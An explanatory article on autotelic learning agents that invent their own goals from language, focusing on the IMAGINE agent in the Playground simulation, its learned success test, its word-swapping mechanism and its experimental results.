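# How human language shapes the goals that self-directed AI agents set for themselves

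## Agents that set their own goals, and where language comes in

An autotelic agent is a learning system, usually a program controlling a robot or a simulated body, that generates, selects and pursues its own goals instead of only carrying out assigned tasks. The word combines the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, or goal). *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), proposed it for work that had grown out of developmental robotics, which builds machines that learn somewhat as children do, and reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Researchers in both fields wanted machines that keep adding to their skills without an engineer listing the skills in advance. Some of them have since given such agents human language, at first through a simulated caregiver who describes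 what the agent has done, and later through a large language model.

Suppose a robot hand sits in a room with a red cup, a jug of water, a potted plant, a cat and a lamp. The hand can move, grip and let go. An agent controlling this hand needs something to practise and a way to check whether an attempt worked.

### From one task to many goals

Reinforcement learning supplies the basic machinery. At each step the agent receives the *state* of the room (where the hand is, where the cup is, whether the fingers are closed) and outputs an action, such as a small movement to the left. A *reward function* then returns a number. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of future rewards,

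R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To teach the hand to lift the cup, an engineer might write a reward of 0 while the cup is in the air and −1 at every other step.

Such a yes-or-no reward is easy to write but hard to learn from, because a beginner almost never lifts the cup by accident and so gets the same −1 on nearly every attempt. Engineers can add hints, such as a bonus for moving closer to the cup, but balancing them takes expertise. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) mentions a cost function for stacking one brick on another that had five terms, each of which needed careful weighting. Once the hand can lift the cup, the engineer has to start again with a new reward for the plant.

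A *goal-conditioned policy* avoids starting over for each goal by taking the current goal as an extra input. One policy can then learn both to lift the cup and to touch the lamp, and practice at one can help with the other. In their survey, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact representation of the goal that the policy can take as input and R_g is a function that measures progress toward it. In other words, a goal is a description of an outcome together with a test of whether that outcome came about. The description may be coordinates for the cup, a picture of the room as it should look, or a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one". The test usually measures a distance when the goal is given as coordinates or a picture, but it has to work as a yes-or-no classifier when the goal is a sentence.

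Early successes are still rare, and the standard remedy is *hindsight relabeling*. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net to the right. An ordinary algorithm learns almost nothing from it, though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further right. Their method therefore stores each episode in the agent's memory at least twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal the episode achieved, and recomputes the rewards for the second copy. If the hand reaches for the cup and knocks it to the left edge of the table, the second copy becomes a successful attempt at "cup at the left edge". This is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the cup moves in response. The method requires an algorithm that can learn from actions aimed at a different goal, and a way to identify a goal that a given state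 satisfies.

Hindsight relabeling can help a lot. In a toy problem where the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target string, a standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without it and 50 bits with it. The same researchers trained a simulated arm to push, slide and pick up objects from yes-or-no rewards alone, and the learned policies also worked on a physical robot. Nine years later, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) call the method "ubiquitous" in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*. Their own system learns more from each step by updating the agent's estimates for all 512 goals of a benchmark at once, and it runs only 34 per cent slower than learning about a single goal.

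### Agents that choose

So far, an engineer has still supplied the goals. An agent can do without them if it has *intrinsic motivation*, the psychologists' term for whatever drives people to seek novelty, surprise or improvement for its own sake, as when a child stacks and topples blocks all afternoon. Programmers imitate it with rewards that the agent computes for itself, and the survey distinguishes two kinds. Knowledge-based motivation concerns prediction. For example, the agent earns a reward when the cat does something that the agent's model of the room did not predict. Competence-based motivation concerns control, and rewards the agent for achieving goals that it set. An autotelic agent is goal-conditioned and has competence-based motivation.

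In each round of practice, the agent observes the room, draws a goal from its store and acts toward it for a while. It scores the result with its own test, relabels the episode in hindsight and updates its policy. More advanced versions also update their store of goals, their test and their rule for choosing what to practise next.

How the agent chooses goals matters because a large store includes trivial and impossible ones. Many systems favour goals of intermediate difficulty, on the theory that these teach the most. Colas and colleagues note that this rule can fail when success depends on chance. If the lamp has a loose switch that works only half the time, "turn on the lamp" will always look like a goal of intermediate difficulty, even though the hand has nothing left to learn about it. Some systems therefore track learning progress, the change in the agent's success rate over time, which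 is zero for the loose switch.

The survey defines autotelic agents broadly, counting any agent that selects its own goals, even if an engineer wrote every goal and every test for reaching it. More fully autotelic agents also learn how to represent goals, which goals are valid and what counts as success.

### Why the goals stayed close to experience

In many systems without language, the engineer defines the space of possible goals, such as any point in a maze or any position on a table within a robot hand's reach. An agent that chooses among table positions can't set itself the goal of watering a plant.

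Other systems learn the goal space from what they have seen. The main example is RIG, which Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) presented in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. The robot first moves at random and collects camera images. These images are used to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short code and can rebuild an image from a code. To set itself a goal, the robot draws a random code and tries to bring about the scene it represents. It measures its progress by the distance between that code and the code of the current camera image, so no person has to score its attempts.

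The robot does imagine, in the sense that a random code can represent a picture no camera ever took, but these pictures are blends of old ones. According to the survey, these agents sample goals only within the convex hull of goals they have already encountered, that is, between known points and never beyond them. When the network does stray from experience, it may produce impossible goals. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) describes goals in which objects float in mid-air or sink into solid surfaces. Its method scores each candidate goal for physical plausibility and reachability, which filters out bad goals but adds no new kind of goal.

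Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's sense of direction toward a distant goal is unreliable while it has no experience of the region. Their agents receive a final goal from outside but practise on intermediate targets, which the system picks from states the agent has already visited. In a maze for a simulated humanoid, an agent trained this way reached the final goal in about 8 per cent of test episodes, with wide variation between runs, while the same agent aimed straight at the final goal never reached it. On three pushing tasks, where the agent came upon the goal early, aiming straight at it succeeded more often. In two small test mazes, a learned generator of targets did better than picking from visited states.

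Systems that set all their own goals also rely on visited states. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trains a separate search policy to seek out states that are hard for the main policy to reach. The system samples candidate goals from the states this search policy passes through and picks one of medium difficulty. The range of goals expands, but each goal is a state that some part of the system has already visited.

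Goals of this kind are also very specific. A picture of the room fixes the position of everything in it. Matthews and colleagues note that people usually mean something looser, such as "wash up the dishes", which many different states would satisfy. Their benchmark is a video game that generates a new world for every episode, so the agent never sees the same view twice and target states are useless. They instead wrote 512 conditions, such as "stand next to a tree". These are closer to what people mean by goals, but the researchers had to come up with them.

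### Two jobs for language

Language offers a way past both limits, as a means of conveying thoughts and as a means of thinking. Philosophers have long argued over these two roles, with views ranging from the claim that language only conveys thoughts that exist without it to the claim that thought is possible only in language. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) take a position between these extremes and want artificial agents to use language in both ways.

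Communication is one way language can shape an agent's goals. Suppose a person watches an agent's hand and says, "You picked up the red cup." Many other things were true at the end of that episode, such as the wrist having turned twelve degrees and the jug standing left of the lamp, but from the remark the agent can learn which one the person thought worth mentioning. An agent that hears "red" used of a cup, a ball and a book can also learn to attend to colour and disregard shape. Hindsight relabeling can use the remark immediately, because a sentence about what has just happened can serve as a goal, and the agent already has one example of achieving it.

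In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) accept this kind of influence as necessary for agents to be useful. They write that an agent that decided everything alone, with no consideration for people's needs, would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They propose letting agents choose their own goals while teachers shape how the agents represent goals or which ones they select.

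An agent can also use language to think up new goals. If it has heard "grasp the plant", "water the plant" and "grasp the red cup", it can put together "water the red cup", a goal that nobody has described to it and that it has never carried out. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, a system that invents goals by swapping words in this way. It was inspired by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children turn the speech around them into a tool for their own thought. Swapping words can take the agent beyond anything it has seen, whereas blending two pictures only gives something between them, and each part of the new goal is still familiar.

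To practise such a goal, the agent must make sense of a combination it has never met, an ability known as compositional generalization. In experiments, agents that follow instructions have shown this ability. After learning to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table, they could grasp green ones and put blue ones on the table without further training. However, Colas and colleagues observe in the 2022 paper that feeding a cat differs from feeding a plant, although both involve bringing supplies, so the familiar case gives only a useful first guess.

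### What it takes for a goal to be one that people mean

A sentence made of familiar words may still mean nothing, or something nobody intended. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) apply the linguistic distinction between syntax and semantics to goals. A goal's syntax is its form, which includes its representation and the rules for combining it with others. Its semantics is what the form refers to, which in their main example is a ranking of ways to behave, from better to worse. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but mean nearly the same thing.

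Forms are easy to combine, but the good behaviours that go with them do not combine in the same way. Abel and Ho picture a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Swapping words in a sentence likewise operates on form. The new sentence's meaning for the agent depends on the policy and, above all, on the test.

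Whether a self-set goal stays within what people mean is therefore really three questions:

- Is the goal *intelligible*? Its description makes sense to a person, whether or not anyone could achieve it.
- Is it *endorsed*? The people concerned would want the agent to pursue it.
- Is the success test *faithful*? It counts as success what people would count as success for that description.

The answers can come apart, as a few goals for the hand show.

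| Goal | Test | Intelligible? | Endorsed? | Faithful test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water the plant" | Dry soil becomes moist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Water the plant" | The jug touches the pot | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Water the lamp" | The lamp gets wet | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Grow the lamp" | Water reaches the lamp | Yes | No | No |
| "Go the red water" | None that a person could check | No | No | No |

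With the jug-and-pot test, the hand can score successes all day by resting a full jug against the pot while the plant dies. A householder reading the agent's list of goals would find nothing wrong. With "water the lamp", the agent does exactly what the sentence says, but the householder doesn't want the lamp watered. "Grow the lamp" is modeled on "grow red lamp", an example from IMAGINE of a goal that is grammatical but infeasible. No outcome should count as growing a lamp, so any test that ever reports success is wrong.

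It can be hard to notice that a test is unfaithful to its goal. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner who adopts the sensible intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. If improvement earns reward and getting slower carries no penalty, the best strategy is to slow down and speed up repeatedly. Other tests check too little. "Shake the cup" describes a movement, so a test that checks only the final state gives the same result for a shaken cup and an untouched one.

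Hindsight relabeling can also create goals from outcomes that people don't endorse. If the hand knocks over the plant and the person says, "You broke the flowerpot," the method can turn the complaint into a goal like any other. The simulated caregiver in IMAGINE could not cause this problem because Colas and colleagues programmed it to mention only outcomes that they considered meaningful, whereas real people also talk about what went wrong.

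This three-way split is a tool for comparing individual systems and experiments, and it does not come from the literature on autotelic agents. Each question needs different evidence. A reader can judge intelligibility from the sentence alone. Judging endorsement requires asking people, who may disagree, as the owner of the cat and the owner of the plant might well do. Judging faithfulness requires comparing the test's results with people's judgments of the same episodes.

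## IMAGINE: how an agent makes new goals by swapping words

IMAGINE (Intrinsic Motivations And Goal INvention for Exploration) is an agent that invents goals by swapping words. To do this, it needs a vocabulary, a way of telling whether a new sentence has come true, and a policy that can act on it. It starts with none of these, and Colas and colleagues gave it no list of goals or reward either. They chose not to use a pre-trained language model because they wanted to model a child who learns what words mean while finding out what it can do. The agent learns language only from a scripted social partner that describes the results of its play.

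### Playground and its scripted partner

The agent acts in Playground, a simulated square seen from above. The researchers kept it simple so that they could study goal invention separately from the problems of vision and full natural language. The agent is a small disc, drawn as a hand, that starts each episode in the middle of the square. At every step its policy outputs three numbers. Two move the hand a short distance, and the third opens or closes the gripper, which can hold one object at a time.

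Each scene contains three objects from a set of 32 types: ten animals (including a fly and a human), ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, food and water. The program gives every object a random position, size and shade of red, green or blue. Animals grow when the hand brings them food or water. Plants grow only with water, and furniture does not grow, so what the agent must do to "grow" something depends on the noun that follows the verb.

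The agent receives numbers rather than an image of the scene. They describe its own body, each object's type, position, colour and size, and whether the hand is holding the object. The agent also receives the change in each number since the episode began, because a single snapshot can't show that something has grown. The numbers don't identify which objects are animals or plants, so the agent has to work out from the partner's sentences which objects those words cover.

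The sentences follow a small grammar with three verbs. "Go" takes one of nine zones, as in "go bottom left". "Grasp" takes a colour or the word "any", followed by an object or a category, as in "grasp any animal". "Grow" works the same way but applies only to living things. There are also forms such as "grasp any blue thing". Colas and colleagues count 256 achievable goals, but the grammar as printed gives 255. Flowersteam's *LittleZoo* later rebuilt the environment in text, with typed commands as actions and written scene descriptions as observations, so that language models can act in it.

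The social partner is a hand-written function. When an episode ends, it outputs every sentence in its repertoire that is true of the final state. If the hand is holding a red door, the grammar allows five sentences about the door: "you grasp red door", "you grasp any door", "you grasp red furniture", "you grasp any furniture" and "you grasp any red thing". The agent deletes the word "you" and stores the rest as goals, so "you grasp red door" becomes the goal "grasp red door", whatever the agent had been trying to do. The partner's sentences are limited to the three verbs, so it has none for carrying the door from one corner to another.

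The researchers also kept 64 achievable goals out of the partner's repertoire to test the agent on them later. Most involve growing plants. For example, the partner never gives the description "you grow red tree", even when a red tree has just grown.

The partner describes outcomes and also arranges the scene. At the start of an episode, the agent picks a goal and passes it to the partner, which makes sure the necessary objects are present. For "grasp red cat", the partner adds a red cat, and for any goal that starts with "grow", it also adds a supply. Random objects fill the remaining places. If all three objects were random, about three scenes in a hundred would include a red cat. Colas and colleagues relate this arrangement to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of things a child can do with help but not yet alone.

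The partner's help goes beyond language. Colas and colleagues have it add food or water when the goal is to grow an animal, but only water when the goal is to grow a plant. The partner never says that plants need water, but it makes water available whenever the agent tries to grow one.

A reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues asked how the partner sets up the scene when the agent has imagined an impossible goal. Under the rule just described, the partner would respond to "grow red lamp" by adding a red lamp and some supply, although the rule specifies which supply only for animals and plants. The partner cannot refuse a goal, whereas a parent would probably ask a child why they wanted to grow a lamp.

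### From descriptions to a success test

The partner never tells the agent whether it reached its goal, so the agent has to learn to judge this from the partner's descriptions. Each description of a final state becomes a positive example for that state, and every other goal the agent knows becomes a negative one. An agent that knows a hundred goals and ends an episode holding a red door might collect half a dozen positive examples and more than ninety negative ones. A neural network learns from these examples to predict whether a state satisfies a goal, and its yes-or-no prediction is the agent's reward.

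The negative examples are correct only because the partner mentions every true sentence in its repertoire. If it left out "you grasp any door" while the hand was holding one, the agent would learn that holding a door does not count as grasping it. Colas and colleagues also assume that the partner is always present and never wrong. They ran further experiments that relaxed the first two assumptions but not the third, and a reviewer asked why.

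Imagined goals get no positive or negative examples. The partner's silence counts as a "no" only for goals that the partner describes at some point, and it never describes "grow green tree". When the agent tests itself on that sentence, it relies entirely on what it has learned from similar ones, such as "grow green lion" and "grasp green tree". If its guess is wrong, nothing in the system corrects it. People decided what counts as success for known goals when they wrote the partner's rules, but the agent decides this itself for imagined goals.

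IMAGINE also uses the same test for hindsight relabeling. Earlier language agents got their substitute goals from a hand-written function or a separately trained generator. For each remembered step, IMAGINE scans a list of 40 candidate goals, known and imagined, and favours those that its own test scores as achieved, so that about half of the practice material consists of successes. An old episode can therefore become a successful attempt at a goal that nobody ever described, with success judged only by the agent's test. Relabeling makes practice much more efficient, but it also passes errors in the test directly into the policy.

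### One object at a time

To apply its test to new sentences, the agent must find the parts they share with old ones. Its language encoder is a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and turns it into a list of 100 numbers, written g. Each word starts out as an arbitrary label, so at first nothing links "red" and "blue" as colours. The encoder trains together with the reward function and learns only what helps predict the partner's descriptions.

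The reward function then applies the encoded goal to each object in turn:

R(s, g) = NN_OR( [ NN_R( s_obj(i) ⊙ α_g ) ] for i = 1, …, N )

The term s_obj(i) contains the numbers that describe object i and the agent's body, and N is the number of objects, here three. The term α_g is a list of weights between 0 and 1 that the system computes from the goal. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a weight near 0 nearly removes a feature and a weight near 1 leaves it almost unchanged. The network NN_R turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 for whether object i satisfies the goal. Finally, NN_OR outputs 1 if any score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

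Suppose the goal is "grasp red cat" and the scene contains a red cat in the hand's grip, a green cactus and a blue sofa. The scores for the three objects might be 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. One of them is above 0.5, so the reward is 1. If the hand were holding the sofa instead, all three scores should be low and the reward would be 0. Colas and colleagues combined the scores with a small network trained in advance to imitate a logical "or", instead of an ordinary "or" written in code, because errors in the final answer can then be passed back through the network to adjust how the sentence is interpreted.

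The weights show which features the agent uses to interpret a sentence. For "go top" they emphasize the hand's vertical position, and for "grow" sentences they emphasize the change in an object's size. The weights for nouns are less intuitive. Each object has 32 entries for its type, with a 1 in the entry for what it is and 0 in the others. For "grow any dog", the weights zero out the dog entry and keep the rest. A dog then has zeros in all 32 entries while a cat still has its 1, so the network identifies a dog by the missing 1.

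Meanings transfer because the same network, NN_R, evaluates every object. What it learns about "red" from cats and sofas also applies to trees, wherever they come in the list of objects. To measure how much this design helps, Colas and colleagues used 50,000 recorded episodes to train an alternative network that takes in the whole scene at once. They compared the two by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. On goals from the partner's repertoire, the object-by-object design scored 0.98 and the whole-scene design 0.60. On the goals they had held back, the scores were 0.64 and 0.22.

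The object-by-object design is clearly better, but the agent's test agrees almost perfectly with the partner only on sentences the partner has used. The score falls from 0.98 on those sentences to 0.64 on sentences the partner has not used, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for the lower score. This drop matters for whether self-set goals keep their meaning.

The policy has the same structure but its own weights. It processes each object separately, adds up the results and converts the sum into a movement. Judging objects one at a time restricts what a goal can be about. Whether the agent has achieved "Put the cat to the left of the lamp" depends on the two objects together, so it can't be determined by scoring each one alone. Colas and colleagues mention goals such as "grasp any X left of Y" as a possible extension.

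### Which words can trade places

The agent makes up new sentences with a much simpler mechanism that uses no neural network. It comes from construction grammar, a linguistic approach which holds that children first imitate whole patterns, then notice which words can fill the same slot, and only later combine more abstract patterns. A child who has heard "more milk" and "more juice" may treat "milk" and "juice" as interchangeable and use one where they have heard only the other.

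The program treats two words as equivalent if two sentences differ only by those words. It compares each known goal in turn with a list of templates, which starts out empty. If the goal differs from every template by two or more words, the program adds it to the list. If the goal differs from a template by exactly one word, the program instead puts the two differing words in a set of equivalents. If one of them already belongs to a set, the other joins it. In a second pass, the program replaces words in the templates with their equivalents and keeps every result that is not already a known goal.

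Suppose the partner has so far given the agent three goals.

1. "Grasp red lion" comes first, so it becomes a template.
2. "Grow red lion" differs from that template only in its verb. The program records {grasp, grow} as equivalent.
3. "Grasp green tree" differs from "grasp red lion" in both colour and noun, so it becomes a second template.
4. In the second pass, replacing "grasp" in "grasp red lion" gives "grow red lion", which the agent already knows. Replacing it in "grasp green tree" gives "grow green tree", which is new.

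The agent now has a goal that it has never heard or achieved. A fourth description, "grasp green lion", would make "red" and "green" equivalent, and also "lion" and "tree". The agent could then also form the goal "grasp red tree".

The program treats two words as equivalent only because they have appeared in the same place. It ignores the difference between grasping and growing, and it has no information about which things can grow. From "grasp red lion" and "grasp red lamp", it learns that "lion" and "lamp" are interchangeable, so it can turn "grow red lion" into "grow red lamp".

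When imagination is on, the agent draws a known goal half of the time and an imagined one the other half. Colas and colleagues' method doesn't check whether an imagined goal makes sense before the agent pursues it for an episode.

### Sorting the 136 new sentences

Once the agent has heard everything the partner can describe, swapping words produces 136 sentences that are not already known goals, all listed in the paper's *Supplementary Material*. Of these, 56 are achievable goals that the researchers had held back for testing, 12 are ungrammatical, and 68 are well formed but impossible. The printed list has 70 entries in the last group because "grow any water" and "grow green water" each appear twice.

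| Kind of sentence | Number | Example | Makes sense to a person? | Possible in Playground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grow" with a plant or "living thing" | 44 | "grow green tree" | Yes | Yes |
| "Grasp" with "fly" or "animal" | 8 | "grasp any animal" | Yes | Yes |
| Pairings of colour and object that the partner avoids | 4 | "grasp red tree" | Yes | Yes |
| "Grow" with furniture | 44 | "grow red lamp" | Yes | No |
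| "Grow" with food, water or "supply" | 12 | "grow any water" | Yes | No |
| Unusual pairs of zone words | 12 | "go left top" | Mostly | No, by the paper's count |
| Two colours at once | 8 | "grasp red blue thing" | No | No |
| Opposite directions | 4 | "go left right" | No | No |

In both groups of 44, the program attaches the verb "grow", which it has seen only with animals, to other nouns. The results with plants are all real skills that the agent can learn without anyone having described them, while the results with furniture are all impossible. A person knows that trees grow and lamps do not, but the partner's sentences describe both in the same way, as things to grasp.

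The ungrammatical strings come from treating a whole class of words as interchangeable even where their slots differ slightly. "Grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" make "any" and "red" equivalent. Swapping them works in most sentences, but it turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

The zone goals are harder to classify. Someone told to "go left top" would probably head for the top left corner, which the agent can reach. But the grammar contains only "go top left", and the reversed version is listed as unachievable.

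Two measures summarize how well the mechanism works. *Coverage* is the share of the test goals that the agent imagines, which is 56 of 64, or 87.5 per cent. *Precision* is the share of imagined goals that are achievable. Colas and colleagues report it as 45 per cent, but by their definition it should be 41 per cent, because 56 of the 136 imagined sentences are achievable. The published figure leaves out the 12 ungrammatical sentences and so divides 56 by 124.

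The correction is small, but precision matters. In later experiments, a less precise version of the mechanism lost most of the benefit of imagining goals. Precision also affects what the agent practises. Half of all episodes go to imagined goals, and 80 of the 136 imagined goals are ungrammatical or listed as impossible. If the agent draws evenly among the 136, about 29 per cent of its practice goes to goals it cannot achieve.

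Precision is a poor guide to whether people would understand the goals, though. Colas and colleagues remark that sentences such as "grow any lamp" are meaningful to humans, and by that standard 124 of the 136 sentences, or 91 per cent, are intelligible. On the project's web page, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two kinds of failure, captioning a video of the hand trying to grow furniture as "crazy goals" and one of it going "left-right" as "meaningless goals". An observer could recognize what the agent is attempting in the first video, even though it is bound to fail.

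Neither measure tests whether people would approve of a goal. In Playground, nothing can break, no one is there to object, and the researchers wrote every outcome that the partner describes. In a house, "water the lamp" would raise the precision score because it is achievable, even if no one wanted it done.

The *Supplementary Material* proposes a filter, which the researchers left for future work. The agent would train several reward functions instead of one and compare their outputs on the same episodes. If the outputs for a sentence matched, its meaning would presumably follow from what the agent had learned; otherwise, the agent would drop the sentence as meaningless. This might well remove "go left right", but it would be less likely to remove "grow red lamp", because several good reward functions should all show that the lamp has not grown. To drop that goal, the agent would have to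 notice that it never makes progress on it. The supplement also suggests choosing goals by learning progress, which would address this.

### Where the vocabulary ends

Swapping can only rearrange words that the partner has used. Colas and colleagues showed this with the word "flower". Flowers are one of the ten kinds of plant, so they appear in scenes, and the hand can grip and water them like any other plant. But because the partner never uses the word, the agent has no known sentence in which "flower" takes the place of another word. The word never enters a set of equivalents, so the agent can't imagine "grasp red flower" or any of the other seven flower goals. These eight are the only test goals that swapping misses, which is why its coverage is 87.5 per cent.

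The mechanism also does not help when someone else supplies an unfamiliar word. Colas and colleagues tested the agent directly on the flower goals, reasoning that it might work out what "grasp any flower" means by elimination, since the flower would be the only object in the scene without a familiar name. The policy failed on these goals, and the researchers suggest that an unknown word disturbs the encoder.

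Sentence patterns limit the agent's goals, as words do. Each imagined goal has the shape of a sentence the partner has already produced. The partner produces no sentences about doing two steps, leaving something alone or where an object should end up, so the agent can't invent goals of those kinds. In Playground, the supply of new goals ends early, although Colas and colleagues present goal imagination as a key to open-ended learning. The agent discovers all the partner's sentences near the start of training, and after that it can't imagine any goals beyond the 136.

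The reviewers also noted this limit, calling the language very constrained and 256 goals few. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper by Colas and colleagues but thought it would benefit from a richer grammar and goal space. One reviewer also questioned the description of imagined goals as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in the agent's experience, because new combinations of old parts can be quite ordinary under a good model of those parts.

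Colas and colleagues say they kept the set of goals small to control the environment's complexity. They believe the method could scale to more realistic language, since other researchers have used similar substitutions to generate extra training data for language tasks. They also think it would be interesting to combine goal imagination with pre-trained language models, although that would abandon the premise of an agent that learns language from scratch. Some of them later did this in LMA3, a system in which a language model replaces both the scripted partner and the fixed list of words.

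## IMAGINE: what the agents did with goals nobody had described

To test whether practising imagined goals helps an agent, Colas and colleagues trained agents under three conditions. Some began to imagine goals after 6,000 episodes, and others after 48,000, half-way through training. The rest never did, and practised only the goals the partner had described. Each condition had ten runs, which started from different random numbers. The researchers scored each agent by having it attempt every goal 30 times in newly generated scenes and averaging its success rates.

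The IMAGINE agents succeeded in about 95 per cent of attempts at goals that the partner describes. The results on the 64 goals that the researchers had kept out of the partner's descriptions are more informative. Agents that imagined goals scored 0.76 on these, against 0.51 for agents that never did, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

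The 64 goals differ in difficulty, though. Twelve only require the agent to combine words it already knows, as in "grasp red tree" or "grasp any fly", and agents did very well on these without imagination. Eight contain the unknown word "flower", and the agents failed on them. The other 44 involve growing plants, or living things in general, and an agent that relies on what it knows about animals should succeed at these about half the time. Assuming success rates of 100 per cent on the easy goals, zero on the flower goals and 50 per cent on the plant goals gives an average of 0.53, close to the measured 0.51. By the same rough arithmetic, a score of 0.76 means that imaginative agents succeeded at a little over 80 per cent of their attempts to grow plants, so nearly all the benefit of imagination in this experiment came from plants.

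### Why practice without a teacher can work

When an agent practises an imagined goal, its only reward comes from a success test that was trained without examples of that goal. A reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues gave the likely explanation for why this practice still helps: it is easier to learn a test that carries over to new goals than a policy that does. For example, trees and lions both get bigger when they grow, so a test that has learned to detect a change in size can detect that a tree has grown, even without training on descriptions of growing trees. The agent still has to learn a different action, because food makes lions grow but not trees. Since it can recognize success before it knows how to achieve it, it can use the test as feedback while it practises.

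The argument depends on the test being right about sentences the partner never used. In the separate trial on recorded episodes, its F1 score was 0.98 on the partner's goals and 0.64 on the held-out ones. In the live runs, where the test and the policy learned together, the test did well on four of the five kinds of held-out goal after 25,000 episodes. Colas and colleagues caution that this second measurement may not be faithful either, because it used episodes collected by a different policy. The agents that began imagining after 6,000 episodes probably practised for a while against a test that was still poor, but they finished well ahead anyway.

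The test did badly on the flower goals because it had no basis for interpreting "grow red flower". The agents therefore had no useful reward to learn from, and Colas and colleagues conclude that they could not master those goals. In a later comparison, the researchers added the flower goals by hand to those that some agents imagined. Those agents did no better on the held-out goals overall than agents that relied on word-swapping.

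A good test is not enough, however. Colas and colleagues also gave some agents the better test but an undivided policy network, which takes in the whole scene at once instead of one object at a time. These agents scored 0.15 on the held-out goals with imagination and 0.17 without it, a difference well within chance, and succeeded only 40 per cent of the time even on the partner's own goals. The test could detect that a tree had grown, but the policy could not turn that signal into a general skill. The researchers did not fully try the reverse combination, a weak test with a good policy, because the undivided test scored only 0.60 on the partner's goals, which they judged too low to support learning. The claim that imagination needs a test that generalizes therefore rests more on the flower goals and the reasoning above than on a direct comparison.

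### How the agents learned to water plants

The partner tells the agent about growing animals and grasping plants, but never about growing plants. Before the agents began imagining goals, Colas and colleagues asked them to grow plants. The agents sensibly carried a supply to the plant, but they chose food and water equally often, as they would have for an animal.

Once an agent starts to imagine goals, it practises "grow green tree". When it brings food, the tree stays the same size, the test returns 0, and the agent learns that the attempt failed. Water makes the tree grow and the test return 1, so the policy gradually shifts toward bringing water. Hindsight relabeling adds to this shift by letting the agent reuse any episode in which water happened to reach a plant as a successful attempt at growing it. Colas and colleagues call the change *behavioral adaptation*.

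The shift was slow, probably because the agent kept practising with animals, which still grow when given food. Its policy had to keep one habit for lions while learning another for trees. The old habit also helped. Animals accept water as well as food, so about half of the agent's early attempts to grow plants happened to use water. If animals had accepted only food, the agent would have had to discover water some other way.

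The agents brought food half of the time when the goal involved a plant. But the partner supplies only water for those goals, so food would seldom have been within reach. The researchers presumably tested the agents in scenes that held both supplies. If the partner did follow its rule during practice, its choice of supplies partly explains what the agents learned.

Even so, this is the best evidence from IMAGINE that recombining words can lead an agent to a goal people would recognize and accept. The goal makes sense, and the agent's test for it agrees with the rule that the researchers wrote for the partner and withheld from the agent. In the blog post *Vygotskian Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly that language does not have to fit the world perfectly for an agent to use it this way, because the agent can find where the analogy fails and correct itself.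 That holds wherever the world produces a clear result that the agent's test can detect, such as a plant that has not grown.

### Lamps and doors

The rule that produced "grow green tree" also produced "grow red lamp", and the agents pursued that goal too, carrying food or water to pieces of furniture.

Colas and colleagues measured such behaviour with the *interesting interaction count*. They call an interaction interesting if an observer could take it to be goal-directed. The count is the number of such interactions in the last 600 episodes, whether or not the agent was aiming at them. They counted separately the interactions that belong to the partner's goals, those that belong to the held-out goals, and an "extra" set in which the agent brings food or water to furniture or to another supply. Imagination raised the counts for the held-out and extra sets and left the count for the partner's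 goals about the same.

The experiments also included an *oracle*, an agent that could imagine exactly the 64 held-out goals. It never set itself the goal of growing a lamp, and it brought no more supplies to furniture than an agent without imagination. So the other agents fairly clearly visited lamps and doors because of sentences about growing them, not because they were more active or more practised.

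Colas and colleagues regard these attempts as a good sign. An agent that has discovered that animals grow, but doesn't know that doors don't, is making a reasonable guess when it waters a door. They compare it to a child who feeds a doll. This view has some merit, because the agent has the same evidence for "grow red lamp" as for "grow green tree", which is that some things it can grasp also grow. Nobody has told it which guess is right, and an agent that refused to water lamps because it had never seen one grow would have refused to water trees as well.

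The comparison with the doll is loose, though. A child who feeds a doll is pretending, and the game succeeds when the spoon reaches the doll's mouth. IMAGINE's agent can't succeed by pretending to grow a lamp. If its test works properly, the lamp has to get bigger, so the agent will fail every time.

The results also give little reason to think that the furniture goals taught the agents anything, since the oracle, which had none of them, performed about as well on the held-out goals as the agents that imagined everything. The count gives a first attempt at a goal the same weight as a thousandth. An agent that waters a door once is experimenting, but by the end of training it does so out of habit, and it has no way to drop the goal because IMAGINE does not track which goals it is getting better at. The count also reflects the researchers' own idea of what an observer would find purposeful,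 and they report no study in which people watched the agents and judged their behavior.

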